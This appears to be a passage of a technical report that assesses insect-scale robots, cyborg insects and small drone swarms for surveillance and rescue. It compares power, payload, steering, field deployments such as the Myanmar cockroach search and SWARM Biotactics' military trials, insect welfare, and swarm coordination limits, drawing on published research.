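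### Crawling on onboard power

Insect-scale crawlers already carry their own batteries. BHMbot, from Beihang University, is 2 centimetres long and weighs 1.76 grams with its battery, radio and control circuit. In *A wireless controlled robotic insect with ultrafast untethered running speeds*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measured a top speed of 17.5 body lengths (about 35 centimetres) a second and a running time of three minutes.

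Two coils push small magnets back and forth, and linkages turn this motion into a rapid swing of the robot's front legs. Because the front legs are longer than the rear ones, the body tilts upwards, and each backward swing throws the robot up and forward. Driving only one leg makes it turn.

Surprisingly, it used 1.77 watts, nearly as much as the MIT robot's muscles use in a hover. Engineers compare such machines by their cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed:

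COT = *P*/(*mgv*)

Here *m* is mass, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *v* is speed. BHMbot's figure is about 304. The MIT flyer's is about 250 at 68 centimetres a second, leaving out the converter it would need to run on a battery. Running therefore does not save BHMbot any energy per metre. Only about 3 percent of its battery's energy comes out of the actuators as motion, and the coils and circuit board waste most of the rest.

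A robot on the ground can stop at any moment and carry extra weight with little difficulty, because the ground holds it up. One 380-milligram prototype, powered through a wire, ran at 25 body lengths a second while carrying a 2-gram nut. Some prototypes even ran faster with moderate loads, because their bounces became shorter but more frequent. Batteries and electronics can therefore make up 80 percent of BHMbot's mass, while muscles and other flight hardware make up 81 percent of the MIT robot's.

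Unlike the flyer in the duty-cycle table, BHMbot has been built. Its battery delivered about 319 joules in three minutes. Running for half a minute each way would leave an estimated 213 joules, enough for almost 20 hours of listening at 3 milliwatts.

It has also carried a microphone. Liu and colleagues hid a loudspeaker playing an SOS signal in a pile of wooden blocks and steered the robot around stones and puddles to the pile. The robot picked up the signal, sent the sound to a computer and returned to its starting point. Few robots of this size have come as close to performing a complete surveillance task, although the course was a plastic board, the sound was a distress signal and an operator navigated.

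The table compares robots that moved on their own energy supply.

| Robot | Mass (g) | Top speed (cm/s) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBeetle (Southern California) | 0.088 | 0.08 | – |
| DEAnsect (Lausanne) | 1 | 1.2 | – |
| BHMbot (Beihang) | 1.76 | 35 | 3 min |
| HAMR-F (Harvard) | 2.8 | 17 | 4–5 min |
| Three-footed robot (Harbin, May 2026) | 12.2 | 3 | – |
| Wheeled robot (Harbin, July 2026) | 20.9 | 26.5 | 15–70 min |

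The figures for HAMR-F come from *Review on Insect Sized Micro Crawling Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Chinese military university that developed the mosquito-like robot. Zeng and colleagues consider crawlers well suited to military reconnaissance and to search and rescue.

RoBeetle, which burns methanol, has no electronics. *Embodied Intelligence for Advanced Bioinspired Microrobotics* (2025) presents this as a strength, because the fuel valve and the muscle regulate each other mechanically. But nobody can steer it, and it would need almost four hours to cover 10 metres. The same laboratory has since built SPARQ, a crawler that carries its own power source and controller.

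The two Harbin robots are much heavier than the others in the table. The wheeled one runs longer partly because it can carry a larger battery. Li and colleagues call it insect-scale, which fits its 3.9-centimetre length, but it weighs seven times as much as the heaviest robots this report counts as insect-scale. It reached its top speed on smooth glass with a 180-gram load pressing its foot down, and in the 70-minute test it turned in circles at half the drive voltage. Its foot vibrates about 19,800 times a second, a frequency the designers chose because it is near the upper limit of human hearing. After 65 minutes it had warmed to 59 °C, so a thermal camera could probably spot it easily.

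According to an announcement from Harbin Institute of Technology, the lighter one can move in any direction without turning first, and has crossed a maze and detected a gas leak. But it weighs 12 grams, more than the 7-gram quadcopter that already flies on its own battery.

### Where crawlers get stuck

Crawlers carry their energy supply more easily than flyers, but their surroundings limit where they can go. BHMbot took 70 seconds and 27 changes of movement to get through a 73-centimetre course of stones and leaves. That is about 1 centimetre a second, a thirtieth of its top speed. At that rate it would cover less than 2 metres before its battery ran out, compared with about 60 metres at full speed on smooth ground.

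Slopes are difficult too. A wired BHMbot climbed a 6-degree slope at reduced speed. According to *An Untethered Ring-Shaped Miniature Robot with Axisymmetric Vibrations and Non-axisymmetrically Arranged Feet*, Harbin's ring-shaped robot could climb only about 2 degrees on its own battery, partly because the battery supplied too little voltage and power and raised the robot's centre of mass. A step, a thick carpet or the gap under a well-sealed door could stop either machine.

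Some crawlers can climb. Zeng and colleagues describe a version of Harvard's HAMR with electrically adhesive feet that walks up walls and upside down, and a 0.63-gram Tsinghua University robot that climbs vertical surfaces at 8.4 centimetres a second. A climber that carried its own power source could reach a ceiling without using as much power as flight requires. But the climbing HAMR was powered through a wire, and carrying a battery would make climbing much harder.

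Many of the fastest speeds also depend on power supplied through wires. A soft robot called SEMR ran at 70 body lengths a second with outside power but less than 2.5 with its own. *Arc-heating actuated active-morphing insect robots* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.4 body lengths a second for a Beihang robot that can also flatten itself to pass through a gap 70 percent of its height. Flattening matters more than speed for getting into a building. *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025) reports that even walkers without wires often repeat a fixed pattern of steps with no feedback, which leaves them vulnerable when something pushes them off course.

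A drone can carry a crawler past the worst obstacles. Liu and colleagues had a small quadcopter lift BHMbot from the floor to a desktop. The crawler left its compartment, went around a stone and climbed back in for the return trip. But the drone is louder and easier to see than the crawler, and it needs an opening large enough to fly through.

A crawler on the floor would also make a poor camera platform, because furniture blocks much of its view. It would be better at listening. Someone might step on it, but that would not necessarily destroy it. A soft robot from UESTC, a university in Chengdu, weighs just over a gram and has survived a force equal to the weight of 60 kilograms.

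### Hopping over obstacles

A hopping robot can clear obstacles that would stop a crawler, and it needs less lift than a flyer. flyingpenguin's *Scientists Use Hops to Power Up Insect-Sized Flying Robots* quotes a paper on a flapping robot that weighs less than a gram and has a telescopic leg. Its hops range from 1.5 centimetres high at 8.4 hops a second to 20 centimetres high at 2 hops a second.

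The saving comes from the robot rising and falling like a ball for most of each hop, so its wings only have to steer it and replace the energy lost at each landing. Its hop rates support this. An object thrown 20 centimetres into the air comes down after 0.4 seconds, and one thrown 1.5 centimetres after 0.11, which would allow about 2.5 and 9 hops a second, close to the robot's own rates.

The robot still relied on a wire for power and on motion capture for its position. Repeated hopping would also blur a camera's pictures and make a tapping sound on a hard floor. For surveillance, a few hops to get over a doorstep would be more useful than hopping the whole way.

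### Robots smaller than a grain of salt

The smallest programmable robots can wait almost indefinitely but can travel only very short distances. In December 2025, groups led by Marc Miskin at the University of Pennsylvania and David Blaauw at the University of Michigan announced robots measuring about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres. Each has solar cells, a temperature sensor and a processor that the researchers program with flashes of light.

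The robots swim by using electrodes to create an electric field that pushes on ions in the surrounding liquid, and the moving ions drag the water along. This would not work on a dry table. A robot reports the temperature by moving in a coded pattern, which a camera reads through a microscope.

Their solar cells supply about 75 nanowatts, one 40,000th of the power in the listening example. Their small size also limits imaging and communication. Even if a perfect lens 0.2 millimetres wide covered the robot, diffraction would blur every point 5 metres away to a width of 1.7 centimetres. That would leave fewer than four distinguishable points between the pupils of a face, too few for recognition software to work reliably. A Bluetooth antenna should be about a hundred times longer than the robot. These machines may become useful for measurements inside liquids, but better electronics would not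 let them watch a room.

### Sensors that drift on the wind

A device that only has to fall slowly needs no motor. In 2022 Vikram Iyer and colleagues at the University of Washington described in *Nature* a sensor of about 30 milligrams, modelled on a dandelion seed. When they released the sensors from a drone 22 metres up, a gentle breeze carried some as far as 100 metres. Their shape makes them land with their solar cells facing up about 95 percent of the time. They have no battery, so they stop working at night. They measure temperature, humidity, light or pressure and send the readings up to 60 metres by backscatter.

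Nobody can steer these devices after release. If they spread evenly over a circle 100 metres in radius, it would take about 1,250 to average one in each 5-metre square. Together they would weigh less than 40 grams, so a drone could carry them, but they would also land on roofs, in trees and in plain sight. They could monitor conditions across a field, but to record a conversation they would need more power than their solar cells are likely to supply in poor light. A radio transmitter would also have to stay within range to collect the data. Anyone who picked up one of the devices could see that it was a circuit board.

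## Living insects that carry electronics

A cyborg insect is a living insect carrying electronics that steer it or record from it. The insect already walks or flies, feeds itself, and keeps its balance and footing, so the battery only has to power the electronics. But the animal may halt, wander off or stop responding to commands.

### What the insect supplies

A honeybee burns roughly 10 milligrams of sugar in an hour of flight. The MIT robot would need more than 18 grams of battery to hover for an hour with a camera. Per gram of flyer, that is about 140 times the mass of sugar the bee burns. Most of the difference arises because sugar stores about 37 times as much energy per gram as the battery assumed in earlier estimates. The rest comes from the bee's more efficient flight.

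Walking insects have a similar advantage. In *From Lab to Rubble* (2026), an account by the Singapore government's Public Service Division, the engineer Yap Kian Wee says small robots usually run for only a few minutes because their batteries have to power movement as well as electronics. He says the electronics on a cockroach run for four hours.

Steering takes very little of that energy. In *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a current of a few hundred millionths of an ampere at 2.5 volts, which is about a milliwatt or less while the current flows. The crawling robot BHMbot used well over a thousand times as much power to run.

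The insect also chooses its own footing, so a cockroach can climb over stones and leaves without instructions, whereas BHMbot needed frequent commands to get past them. The electronics still have to include a radio link, a stimulator, a camera or microphone, and some way to locate the insect. Most experiments use equipment outside the insect to track its position.

### How steering works

Most researchers stimulate the sense organs to control the insects. A cockroach that touches something with its left antenna tends to turn right, and a weak electrical pulse to that antenna has the same effect. Pulses to the cerci, a pair of short feelers at the rear that detect approaching predators, make the cockroach walk or speed up. *Paraborg*, a project that uses cockroaches to deliver medicine, reports that stronger or more frequent pulses produce sharper turns.

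Other methods act on the muscles or the brain. Burns (2026), in *The world's 9 weirdest real-life cyborg insects*, describes giant flower beetles with electrodes in their flight muscles and their optic lobes, the parts of the brain that process vision. The review *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* reports that stimulating the left and right optic lobes can steer a bee in flight.

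Steering an insect can interfere with the abilities that make it useful. In *Cyborg insect factory*, Lin, Vuong and colleagues (2025) avoided the antennae of their cockroaches partly because implants there destroy the animal's ability to get around obstacles. They instead stimulated a membrane behind the head, which makes the foreleg on the stimulated side contract and turns the insect.

A computer can replace the operator if it has the insect's position and heading. Le and colleagues' program picks a series of targets along a path. If the beetle roughly faces the next target, the program stimulates its wing cases to make it walk faster. Otherwise it stimulates one antenna to turn the beetle, with more frequent pulses for larger heading errors. The cockroaches in *Streamlined shape of cyborg cockroach promotes traversability in confined environments* (2024) sometimes turned or stopped by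 themselves, so their control program had to redirect or restart them.

Training might reduce the number of commands. In *Cercus Electric Stimulation Enables Cockroach with Trajectory Control and Spatial Cognition Training*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly steered cockroaches into one arm of a T-shaped maze. After five sessions, the insects preferred that arm. But a maze with a single junction is much simpler than a building, and the preference may not last long.

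### From DARPA's moths to cockroaches

Scientists have combined insects and electronics since the late 1990s. In 2006 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for proposals to create insect cyborgs. Its programme, HI-MEMS, aimed to bring an insect within 5 metres of a target 100 metres away.

One group implanted electrodes in hawkmoth pupae. The tissue grew around the electrodes, and the adult moths emerged with them in their flight muscles. Burns says this made the connection more stable and reliable than implanting them in adults. But the moths needed a balloon to help carry the equipment, which made them poorly suited to spying, and DARPA eventually abandoned the idea, according to Discover magazine. Alper Bozkurt, one of the engineers, then worked with cockroaches at North Carolina State University. They could carry heavier equipment, and he hoped to use them in rescues.

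In 2009 a second group, at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that radio commands could make large flower beetles take off, stop flying and turn while carrying about 1.3 grams of electronics. Hirotaka Sato, a member of that group, later moved to Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, where his laboratory developed the cockroaches that went to Myanmar.

### What the experiments achieved

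The table compares four animals. The masses of the flower beetle and honeybee are approximate.

| Animal | Body mass (mg) | Load (mg) | Steering result | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower beetle (Berkeley, 2009) | 4,000–10,000 | about 1,300 | started, stopped and turned in flight | human operator |
| Hissing cockroach (Singapore, 2025) | 6,000–8,000 | 2,300, without battery | turned 71 to 80 degrees on average | radio beacons in the outdoor test |
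| Darkling beetle (Queensland and Singapore, 2026) | 500–900 | – | completed up to 73% of runs | motion capture and a wire |
| Honeybee (Beijing, 2025) | about 100 | 74 | followed about nine in ten commands | power through a wire |

The Singapore group's main advance was a camera-guided robot arm that attached the electronics to a cockroach in 68 seconds, compared with about 15 minutes by hand. The insects it equipped turned as well as those prepared by hand, and a command could slow them from 6.3 centimetres a second to 2. The arm succeeded with 87 percent of cockroaches between 5.5 and 6 centimetres long but only 13 percent of the largest, because the hooks did not fit them. A larger mount raised the success rate for big insects to 80 percent.

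The darkling beetles had to follow a curved path 1.1 metres long. Their best success rate, 73 percent, came when the program updated its commands once a second, and they stayed within about 12 millimetres of the path on average. Individual success rates for the five beetles ranged from about 62 to 94 percent. The failures included seven runs that the researchers stopped by accident. But the tests used two things that a beetle inside a wall would not have: motion-capture cameras, which gave the program each beetle's position 100 times a second, and a thin copper wire, which delivered the pulses so that the tests could last longer.

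Reaching a target is easier than following an exact path. TechRadar's *These cyborg cockroaches carry cameras and injectors* reports that the Paraborg cockroaches reached their targets 95 percent of the time. Once there, a cockroach has to hold still while it launches the injector.

The most persistent problem is that insects respond less and less to repeated stimulation. They may learn to ignore the signal (habituation), or the contact between electrode and tissue may deteriorate. In a 2015 report by New Hampshire Public Radio, Bozkurt described the task as trying to override insects' natural instincts.

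Le and colleagues found that with ordinary pulses at 18 to 25 a second, each additional stimulus reduced the beetle's turn by 0.64 degrees. Over 36 stimuli, that adds up to 23 degrees, as much as the average turn. Responses faded even faster at higher pulse rates.

The group then split each stimulus into four short bursts with pauses between them, which helped mainly by making the turns larger from the start. The average turn grew by about 52 percent with the same total charge. The response also faded more slowly, by 30 percent at the highest pulse rates but only about 8 percent at 18 to 25 pulses a second.

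Another method is to alternate between stimulating the antennae and the cerci, which gave more than 100 effective commands in an experiment cited in the review of cyborg animals. The faster darkling beetles needed about 42 stimuli to complete their path, and at that rate 100 commands would move an insect only 2.7 metres. A straight route would need fewer commands, and rests might restore some of the response, but an operator could still run out of effective commands well before the battery was empty.

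### The bee controller from Beijing

A flying insect could cover more ground than a cockroach, but it can carry much less. In 2025 Jieliang Zhao, who also worked on the maze experiment, and his group at the Beijing Institute of Technology described a bee controller weighing 74 milligrams. It stimulates the bee's brain, with a success rate of about 90%, according to press accounts. The same accounts said that the controller still received power through a wire and that a suitable battery would weigh about 600 milligrams, six times as much as the bee.

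A honeybee can carry nectar weighing up to about 80 percent of its own body mass, so this controller takes up nearly all of its capacity. The beetle camera described earlier would add 84 milligrams, not counting its battery. The Beijing experiment is good evidence that a very light device can influence a bee's flight, but a bee carrying this controller could not also carry a camera.

### Cockroaches in the Myanmar earthquake

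Two days after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, four engineers joined Singapore's rescue team with ten Madagascar hissing cockroaches, each fitted with an infrared camera and sensors. Two engineers came from HTX, the government agency that develops technology for Singapore's police and rescue services, and two from Klass Engineering and Solutions. NTU's *AI-powered robot assembles search and rescue cyborg insects* calls the mission the first field deployment of insect-hybrid robots.

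The Star's *Singapore’s cyborg cockroaches helping with search-and-rescue efforts in Myanmar quake* (2025) describes the first search, on 31 March, at a collapsed hospital on a site about the size of two football fields. Rescuers had already searched part of the site with dogs and wanted a deeper check under the rubble. This took the cockroach team about 45 minutes. A machine-learning program checked the sensor data for signs of life, and the engineers received the results by radio. The team went out twice more on 3 April. Lim (2025), in *Operation Lionheart*, HTX's own account, reports a final total of five deployments and 12 sites.

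The cockroaches found no survivors. Yap, one of the HTX engineers, confirms this in the Public Service Division's article, although its headline credits the cockroaches with saving lives. Singapore's team did rescue a man from a collapsed building, but on 30 March, the day before the cockroaches' first search.

There may have been no survivors in the places the cockroaches searched, so the Myanmar operation doesn't show how well they detect people. The engineers' accounts give no figures for how far the insects went into the rubble, how many commands they followed or how often the radio link failed. Ong Ka Hing, the other HTX engineer, mentioned "some technical issues" without saying what they were.

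The accounts establish that the cockroaches stayed in good condition on carrots and water in a city where temperatures reached 38 °C, and that a small team could operate them at a disaster site. In the paper on the MIT robot, Hsiao and colleagues also say that the cockroaches successfully navigated the debris, but the published details are too sparse to support that claim.

Since then, NTU has extended the work to other places that people cannot easily enter. *Insect inspectors* (Poh, 2026) describes cockroaches that look for corrosion and leaks in a mock-up of utility pipes. *Scientists just unveiled "cyborg" cockroaches that can breathe underwater for hours* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a diving suit that supplies a cockroach with oxygen for up to three hours.

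### SWARM Biotactics and the German army

SWARM Biotactics, a company in Kassel, Germany, develops cyborg insects for military reconnaissance. It presented them publicly at an event alongside the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. That June it announced €13 million in funding to move from research to field deployment, according to Silicon Canals' *SWARM Biotactics Raised €13M to Advance Bio-Robotics From Lab to Field*. Harici's *German army considers proposal for cybernetic cockroach swarms* reports that Sven Weizenegger, who heads the German armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub, confirmed to Reuters that the company had made a proposal.

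On 25 February 2026, the company's chief executive, Stefan Wilhelm, said it had deployed its insects with paying NATO customers, including the German armed forces, after field tests in Europe and the United States. tech360.tv's *Cyborg Cockroach Swarms Deployed for NATO Reconnaissance* called this a move to "operational field use". The headline of Army Recognition's *NATO Deploys German Programmable Cyborg Insect Swarms for Urban and Tunnel Reconnaissance* named NATO itself as the user, but having customers in NATO countries does not make the alliance a user. A company could also describe a paid trial as a deployment.

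The best evidence from outside the company points to a trial. On 21 April 2026, the Cyber Innovation Hub released a video in which cockroaches explore a building at the army's reconnaissance school in Munster. The German defence journalist Wiegold (2026), in *Kämpfen mit Kakerlaken*, describes this as part of the first practical trials in the German armed forces. The hub said it was testing whether the insects could give soldiers a picture of a place before they approached it. It listed further sensors, automatic analysis and AI pattern recognition as possible additions. SWARM had shown cockroaches carrying explosives in a promotional video, but Wiegold saw no sign that the army had tested this.

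The video is evidence that German soldiers have tried the insects in a realistic setting, but it is not an independent measurement of how well they work. The hub's description gives no distances, success rates or operating times. SWARM's entry in the Enforce Tac trade-fair catalogue, *SWARM Biotactics GmbH*, says the company can "fully control" its insects, a stronger claim than any of the published experiments supports. IBTimes UK's *AI-Powered Cockroach Spies Could Navigate Hard-To-Reach Zones Where Robots and Humans Fail* reports that Wilhelm has also called them "almost undetectable", again without published tests to support the claim.

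Evan Lerouvillois, the analyst who wrote the Army Recognition article, is more cautious than its headline suggests. He expects the insects to complement small drones over short distances, for example in the first room of a building or around a bend in a tunnel. He also points out that individual insects respond differently and that an enemy could jam their weak radio links.

### Load, power, cold and age

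*Ergonomic Insect Headgear and Abdominal Buckle with Surface Stimulators* reports that a hissing cockroach can carry at most 15 grams, about twice its own weight. Such a load would probably be too bulky to fit through the narrow gaps where cockroaches are useful. Even with the 2.3-gram backpack, the cockroach and its equipment weigh about 8 to 10 grams, more than the 7-gram quadcopter.

The camera needs far more energy than the steering. A small thermal camera of the kind used with phones draws about 150 milliwatts, so running it continuously for four hours would take about 2,200 joules. A battery that stores 450 joules per gram would have to weigh 4.8 grams to supply this. A hissing cockroach could carry that battery, but the battery weighs at least five times as much as a darkling beetle. Engineers can save energy by switching the camera on only when needed, though the operator would then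 see less of the route.

TechSpot describes newer prototypes in which the cockroach pulls a small cart carrying a torch, a camera and a larger battery. The cart takes the weight off the insect's back but makes it harder for the insect to squeeze through rubble. *Fully Implanted Miniature Radio Controller Boosts Cyborg Insect Mobility in Challenging Terrains* instead describes a controller implanted inside the body. This removes the bulk, but a camera would still have to sit outside.

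Solar power could extend operating time in bright places. *A Swarm of Cyborg Insects Might Save You From Disaster* (Funk, 2025) describes a cockroach control module with a solar cell and a rechargeable battery, built by researchers at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. In 2022 the researchers reported that a thin solar film on the insect's abdomen produced 17.2 milliwatts, about as much as the beetle camera uses at five frames a second. The film would produce about 0.03 milliwatts under office lighting and nothing under rubble.

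The darkling beetles' backpack also has a Bluetooth range of only about 10 metres, so its operator would have to be nearby or place a relay within range.

Temperature limits where the insects can work, because their bodies stay close to the temperature of their surroundings. Laboratories keep hissing cockroaches at about 25 °C. The cockroaches coped with the heat in Myanmar, but cold makes them sluggish, and a winter night in Germany would probably stop them from moving.

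Age matters more for some species than for others. Darkling beetles live for about three months, and Le and colleagues used only those between one and two months old. Hissing cockroaches can live for several years, so their electrodes may fail before the insects die.

Even a healthy, responsive insect is hard to keep in one place. Cockroaches prefer dark crevices, which rarely have a good view, and each command to come out or turn round makes them less responsive to later commands. They are therefore better suited to a quick look through a building than to watching one room for hours.

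### The welfare objection

Operators steer an insect by making it react as though it had touched an obstacle or sensed a predator. If insects can suffer, doing this hundreds of times may distress them. In the 2022 review *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons and colleagues compared insect groups against eight criteria for pain and found the strongest evidence in two groups, one of which includes cockroaches. The criteria concern nerves and behaviour, so the evidence cannot establish whether a cockroach feels anything, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

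One reply is that the stimulation does not hurt. Discover calls Bozkurt's pulses brief and painless, but a cockroach cannot report pain, and one would also expect it to turn away quickly if the pulse were unpleasant. Le and colleagues were more careful. They anaesthetised their beetles before implanting and removing the electrodes, regardless of whether insects feel pain, and afterwards kept them like the other beetles. The anaesthetic addresses possible pain from the surgery but not from the stimulation that follows. Some researchers have also used higher voltages to make insects respond again after they had stopped reacting, which strengthens the objection.

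Oversight varies because, as Le and colleagues note, standard ethical rules for research on invertebrates are still being developed. An animal-care committee at Harbin Institute of Technology approved the cockroach experiments in *Toward generic control for soft robotic systems* (2025). Stimulators on the body's surface, like those in *Ergonomic Insect Headgear and Abdominal Buckle with Surface Stimulators*, avoid implants but still act on the insect's senses.

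Defenders can also point out that people kill vast numbers of cockroaches with insecticide for much weaker reasons than the chance to find someone under a collapsed building. This is a strong argument for rescue work if the insects prove able to find survivors, which they have not yet done. In military reconnaissance, the benefit is that soldiers can stay farther from danger, but the insects may be expendable. SWARM advertises its swarms as "loss-tolerant", which implies that some of the insects will not come back.

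## What large numbers of small robots add and what they do not

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local rules. Each robot reacts to its surroundings and its neighbours, and nobody directs the group. *A Survey on Swarming With Micro Air Vehicles* (Coppola, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers expect a swarm to keep working when some robots fail, and to grow or shrink without a redesign.

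Devices launched together are not necessarily a swarm. The drones in a light show mostly follow paths a computer planned in advance, and they find their positions by satellite. Intel flew 2,066 drones outdoors in 2019, a record at the time. The show fails if the central computer fails, and replanning gets harder as the number of drones grows.

Companies often speak loosely of autonomous swarms. *BionicBee*, a brochure from the German automation company Festo, says that the company's 34-gram artificial bees fly "completely autonomously in a swarm". It also says that a central computer sets their paths and that the bees work out their positions using eight radio anchors in the room.

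### What coordination requires of each robot

A robot in a swarm has to locate its neighbours, if only to avoid hitting them. A camera can find them, but only within its field of view and with a lot of computing. A microphone mostly picks up the robot's own noise. Radio is lighter and works in all directions. Two robots can estimate the distance between them from the strength or travel time of a radio signal. To find the direction as well, they have to combine several distance measurements with information about how each robot moved between measurements.

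That calculation fails if the robots fly in parallel at the same speed, because the distance between them never changes. Coppola and colleagues point out that robots without a shared compass direction must all keep moving for the method to work, so robots that had perched to save energy could not locate one another this way.

Many group tasks also need a shared position reference, so that "two metres east of the door" means the same place to every robot. Satellites provide one outdoors. Indoors, researchers usually install anchors or motion-capture cameras, which a surveillance target is unlikely to allow. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) describes indoor positioning without such equipment as a significant challenge for robots with simple sensors.

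The robots can share what they find by radio. Bluetooth reaches about 10 to 20 metres indoors. Short position messages need little data, but each robot uses power to listen as well as to transmit. Detailed maps need far more data. *Ultra-Lightweight Collaborative Mapping for Robot Swarms* (Niculescu, Polonelli and colleagues, 2024) estimates that camera-based mapping needs about 150 megabytes per robot, enough for three to ten robots to saturate a Wi-Fi network.

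Niculescu and colleagues got round this with much simpler maps. Each of their 46-gram drones measures distances in four directions and combines 20 sets of readings into a scan of 640 distances. When a drone reaches a place that it or another drone has already scanned, it finds the shift and rotation that make the two scans overlap, then corrects its whole recorded path to fit. To keep the maps consistent, each drone has a number and aligns its map with those of lower-numbered drones. The maps were accurate to within 30 centimetres, and the drones needed no equipment installed in the room.

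The paper says the method suits even "miniaturized insect-size devices". That may be true of the program, which needs 1.5 megabytes of memory and about 100 milliwatts. But to use the complete system, a robot would have to carry about 10 grams, almost eight times the weight of the MIT robot, and supply up to 1 watt, about half of what that robot's muscles use.

The MIT robot cannot yet fly well with the battery and power electronics that Hsiao and colleagues expect it to need, so it has no spare lift for coordination hardware. Even nano-drones can carry little extra weight. *Borrowed Eyes* (2026) describes a nano-drone that gets its position from a four-legged robot watching it with a stereo camera. A 1.8-gram matte panel attached to the drone helped the camera measure the distance, but it raised the load on the drone's motors from about 54 percent of maximum to 80.5 percent, and the drone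 had to make an emergency landing after 23 seconds.

### The largest groups so far

The table lists some of the most relevant group experiments. The mass is for one robot or equipped insect.

| Group | Mass (g) | Number | Source of position | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilobots | – | 1,024 | infrared signals between robots | formed shapes on a table |
| Cyborg cockroaches | about 8–10 | 20 | motion capture | crossed a sandy field |
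| BionicBees | 34 | 10 | eight radio anchors | flew in formation |
| Crazyflies, 2026 | about 27 | 15 | motion capture | formed patterns |
| Crazyflies, 2019 | 33 | fewer than 10 | onboard sensors and a radio beacon | explored an office and returned |

In 2020, Coppola and colleagues found that groups of flying robots reached the dozens if either positioning or control was external. Groups with both on board were still in single digits. Several papers from 2026 show why this is hard to change. In one of them, *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), a motion-capture system located 15 Crazyflie quadcopters 120 times a second. The same project also flew drones outdoors without external positioning, but only four of them, each large enough to carry a small desktop computer.

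In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026), four Crazyflie drones got the distances to their neighbours from motion capture because they could not carry the sensors. The drones in *MROPE* (2026) could not run the planning program themselves, so outside computers sent them commands 100 times a second. These experiments reasonably test the control rules, but they do not show that the drones could follow them unaided. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports that limited resources "greatly limit what is possible" even for eight larger outdoor quadcopters, each with satellite positioning and a Raspberry Pi 4.

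The 2019 Crazyflie group is more relevant to surveillance. The drones set off in different directions, followed walls to get around obstacles and used radio to avoid one another. *tinySLAM-based exploration with a swarm of nano-UAVs* (2023) explains that they returned by following a beacon at the starting point. In one test they took pictures of dummy victims in an office. *Exploring Unstructured Environments using Minimal Sensing on Cooperative Nano-Drones* (2024) describes a related group that searched for a gas leak by comparing the concentrations its members measured.

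Robots can also spread out without any communication. Leong and Teo (2026), in *Decentralized Scalable Exploration via Emergent Adaptive Lévy Walks on Minimal-Sensing Platforms*, simulated nano-drones that alternate between turning and flying straight. Each drone picks the length *d* of its next flight at random, with a probability proportional to

*d*⁻ᵅ

where *α* is a number between 2 and 3 that each drone draws once at the start. At *α* = 2, a 10-metre flight is 100 times rarer than a 1-metre flight, and at *α* = 3 it is 1,000 times rarer. Some drones therefore search nearby while others roam. Four distance sensors steer them towards open space, which increased the area they covered by 79.6 percent in an empty arena but only 13.6 percent in a cluttered one, compared with random headings.

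This is barely coordination, but it is the kind that a gram-scale robot could come closest to carrying out. Four distance sensors like the one on the MIT robot would weigh 52 milligrams, not counting their circuit boards. The simulated drones did not have to return home, and they flew at half a metre a second, two and a half times as fast as the MIT robot has flown with everything but its power supply on board.

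On the ground, groups can be much larger because robots that stop do not fall. In 2014, 1,024 Kilobots, vibrating robots about 3 centimetres across, arranged themselves into shapes. *Contact-Driven Localization in a Freeform Robotic Self-Assembled Structure* (2026) describes how they get a shared position reference. A few "seed" robots define the starting point, and their neighbours measure their distance from the seeds by infrared and pass the information on from robot to robot. The method works well in a dense crowd on a flat table, but robots scattered through a building would be too far apart to use it.

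Much smaller robots may eventually work in groups as well. *Modular electronic microrobots with on board sensor-program steered locomotion* (2025) describes cubes less than a millimetre across that change their behaviour in response to light, and presents them as a step towards collectives that sense their environment together.

Groups of cyborg insects face a different problem, because each animal responds differently to the same pulse. *Swarm navigation of cyborg-insects in unknown obstructed soft terrain* (Bai, Tran Ngoc and colleagues, 2024) describes a control rule modelled on tourists following a guide. Only the lead cockroach receives the location of the goal. A follower with enough neighbours can walk freely, and pulses steer it back towards the leader or the crowd if it strays. In ten trials, 20 cockroaches reached the goal area in a 3.5 by 3.5 metre field with rocks and small hills.

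The followers were unstimulated half the time, compared with about a quarter for the leader, which should slow the loss of response that limits single insects. The rule also reduced entanglements by more than 85 percent compared with a standard flocking method, which stimulated insects to move apart and often made them climb over each other. Contact with neighbours sometimes helped. One overturned cockroach struggled for 26.5 seconds, then grabbed a passing one and was upright 4.5 seconds later.

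Bai and colleagues used motion capture to get every insect's position and left onboard positioning to future work. *Zoborg*, a paper on climbing beetles, notes that the group could not climb vertical walls. In the medicine-delivery project *Paraborg*, the coordinated group was two insects, each controlled remotely.

No published experiment appears to have shown a coordinated group of untethered flyers weighing under 3 grams each. The MIT robot flew alone and was tethered by a wire, and the dandelion-like sensors described earlier do not coordinate.

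### How many robots keep one in the air

Even without coordination, robots could take turns. If a robot flies for time *t* and then needs time *c* to recharge, the number needed to keep one watching a place at distance *d* is

*N* = (*t* + *c*)/(*t* − 2*d*/*v*)

where *v* is its speed. The bottom of the fraction is the time left for watching after the trips there and back. A robot that flies for one minute and recharges for an hour has a cycle of 61 minutes, so it takes 61 robots to keep one in the air. The table shows how quickly the number rises with distance, at the MIT robot's top speed of 68 centimetres a second with onboard sensors.

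| Robot | Distance to target (m) | Watching time per flight | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute flyer | 0 | 60 s | 61 |
| One-minute flyer | 7 | 40 s | 92 |
| One-minute flyer | 14 | 20 s | 183 |
| One-minute flyer | 19 | 4 s | 915 |
| Crazyflie (seven-minute flight) | 0 | 7 min | 10 |
| One-minute flyer that perches to listen | 10 | 15.7 h | 2 |

Beyond about 20 metres, no number of robots is enough, because each would have to turn back before it arrived. Within that distance, faster charging would reduce the number needed. With a 12-minute charge, keeping one robot in the air would take 13 robots instead of 61. Perching helps far more, although in this example the robot only listens.

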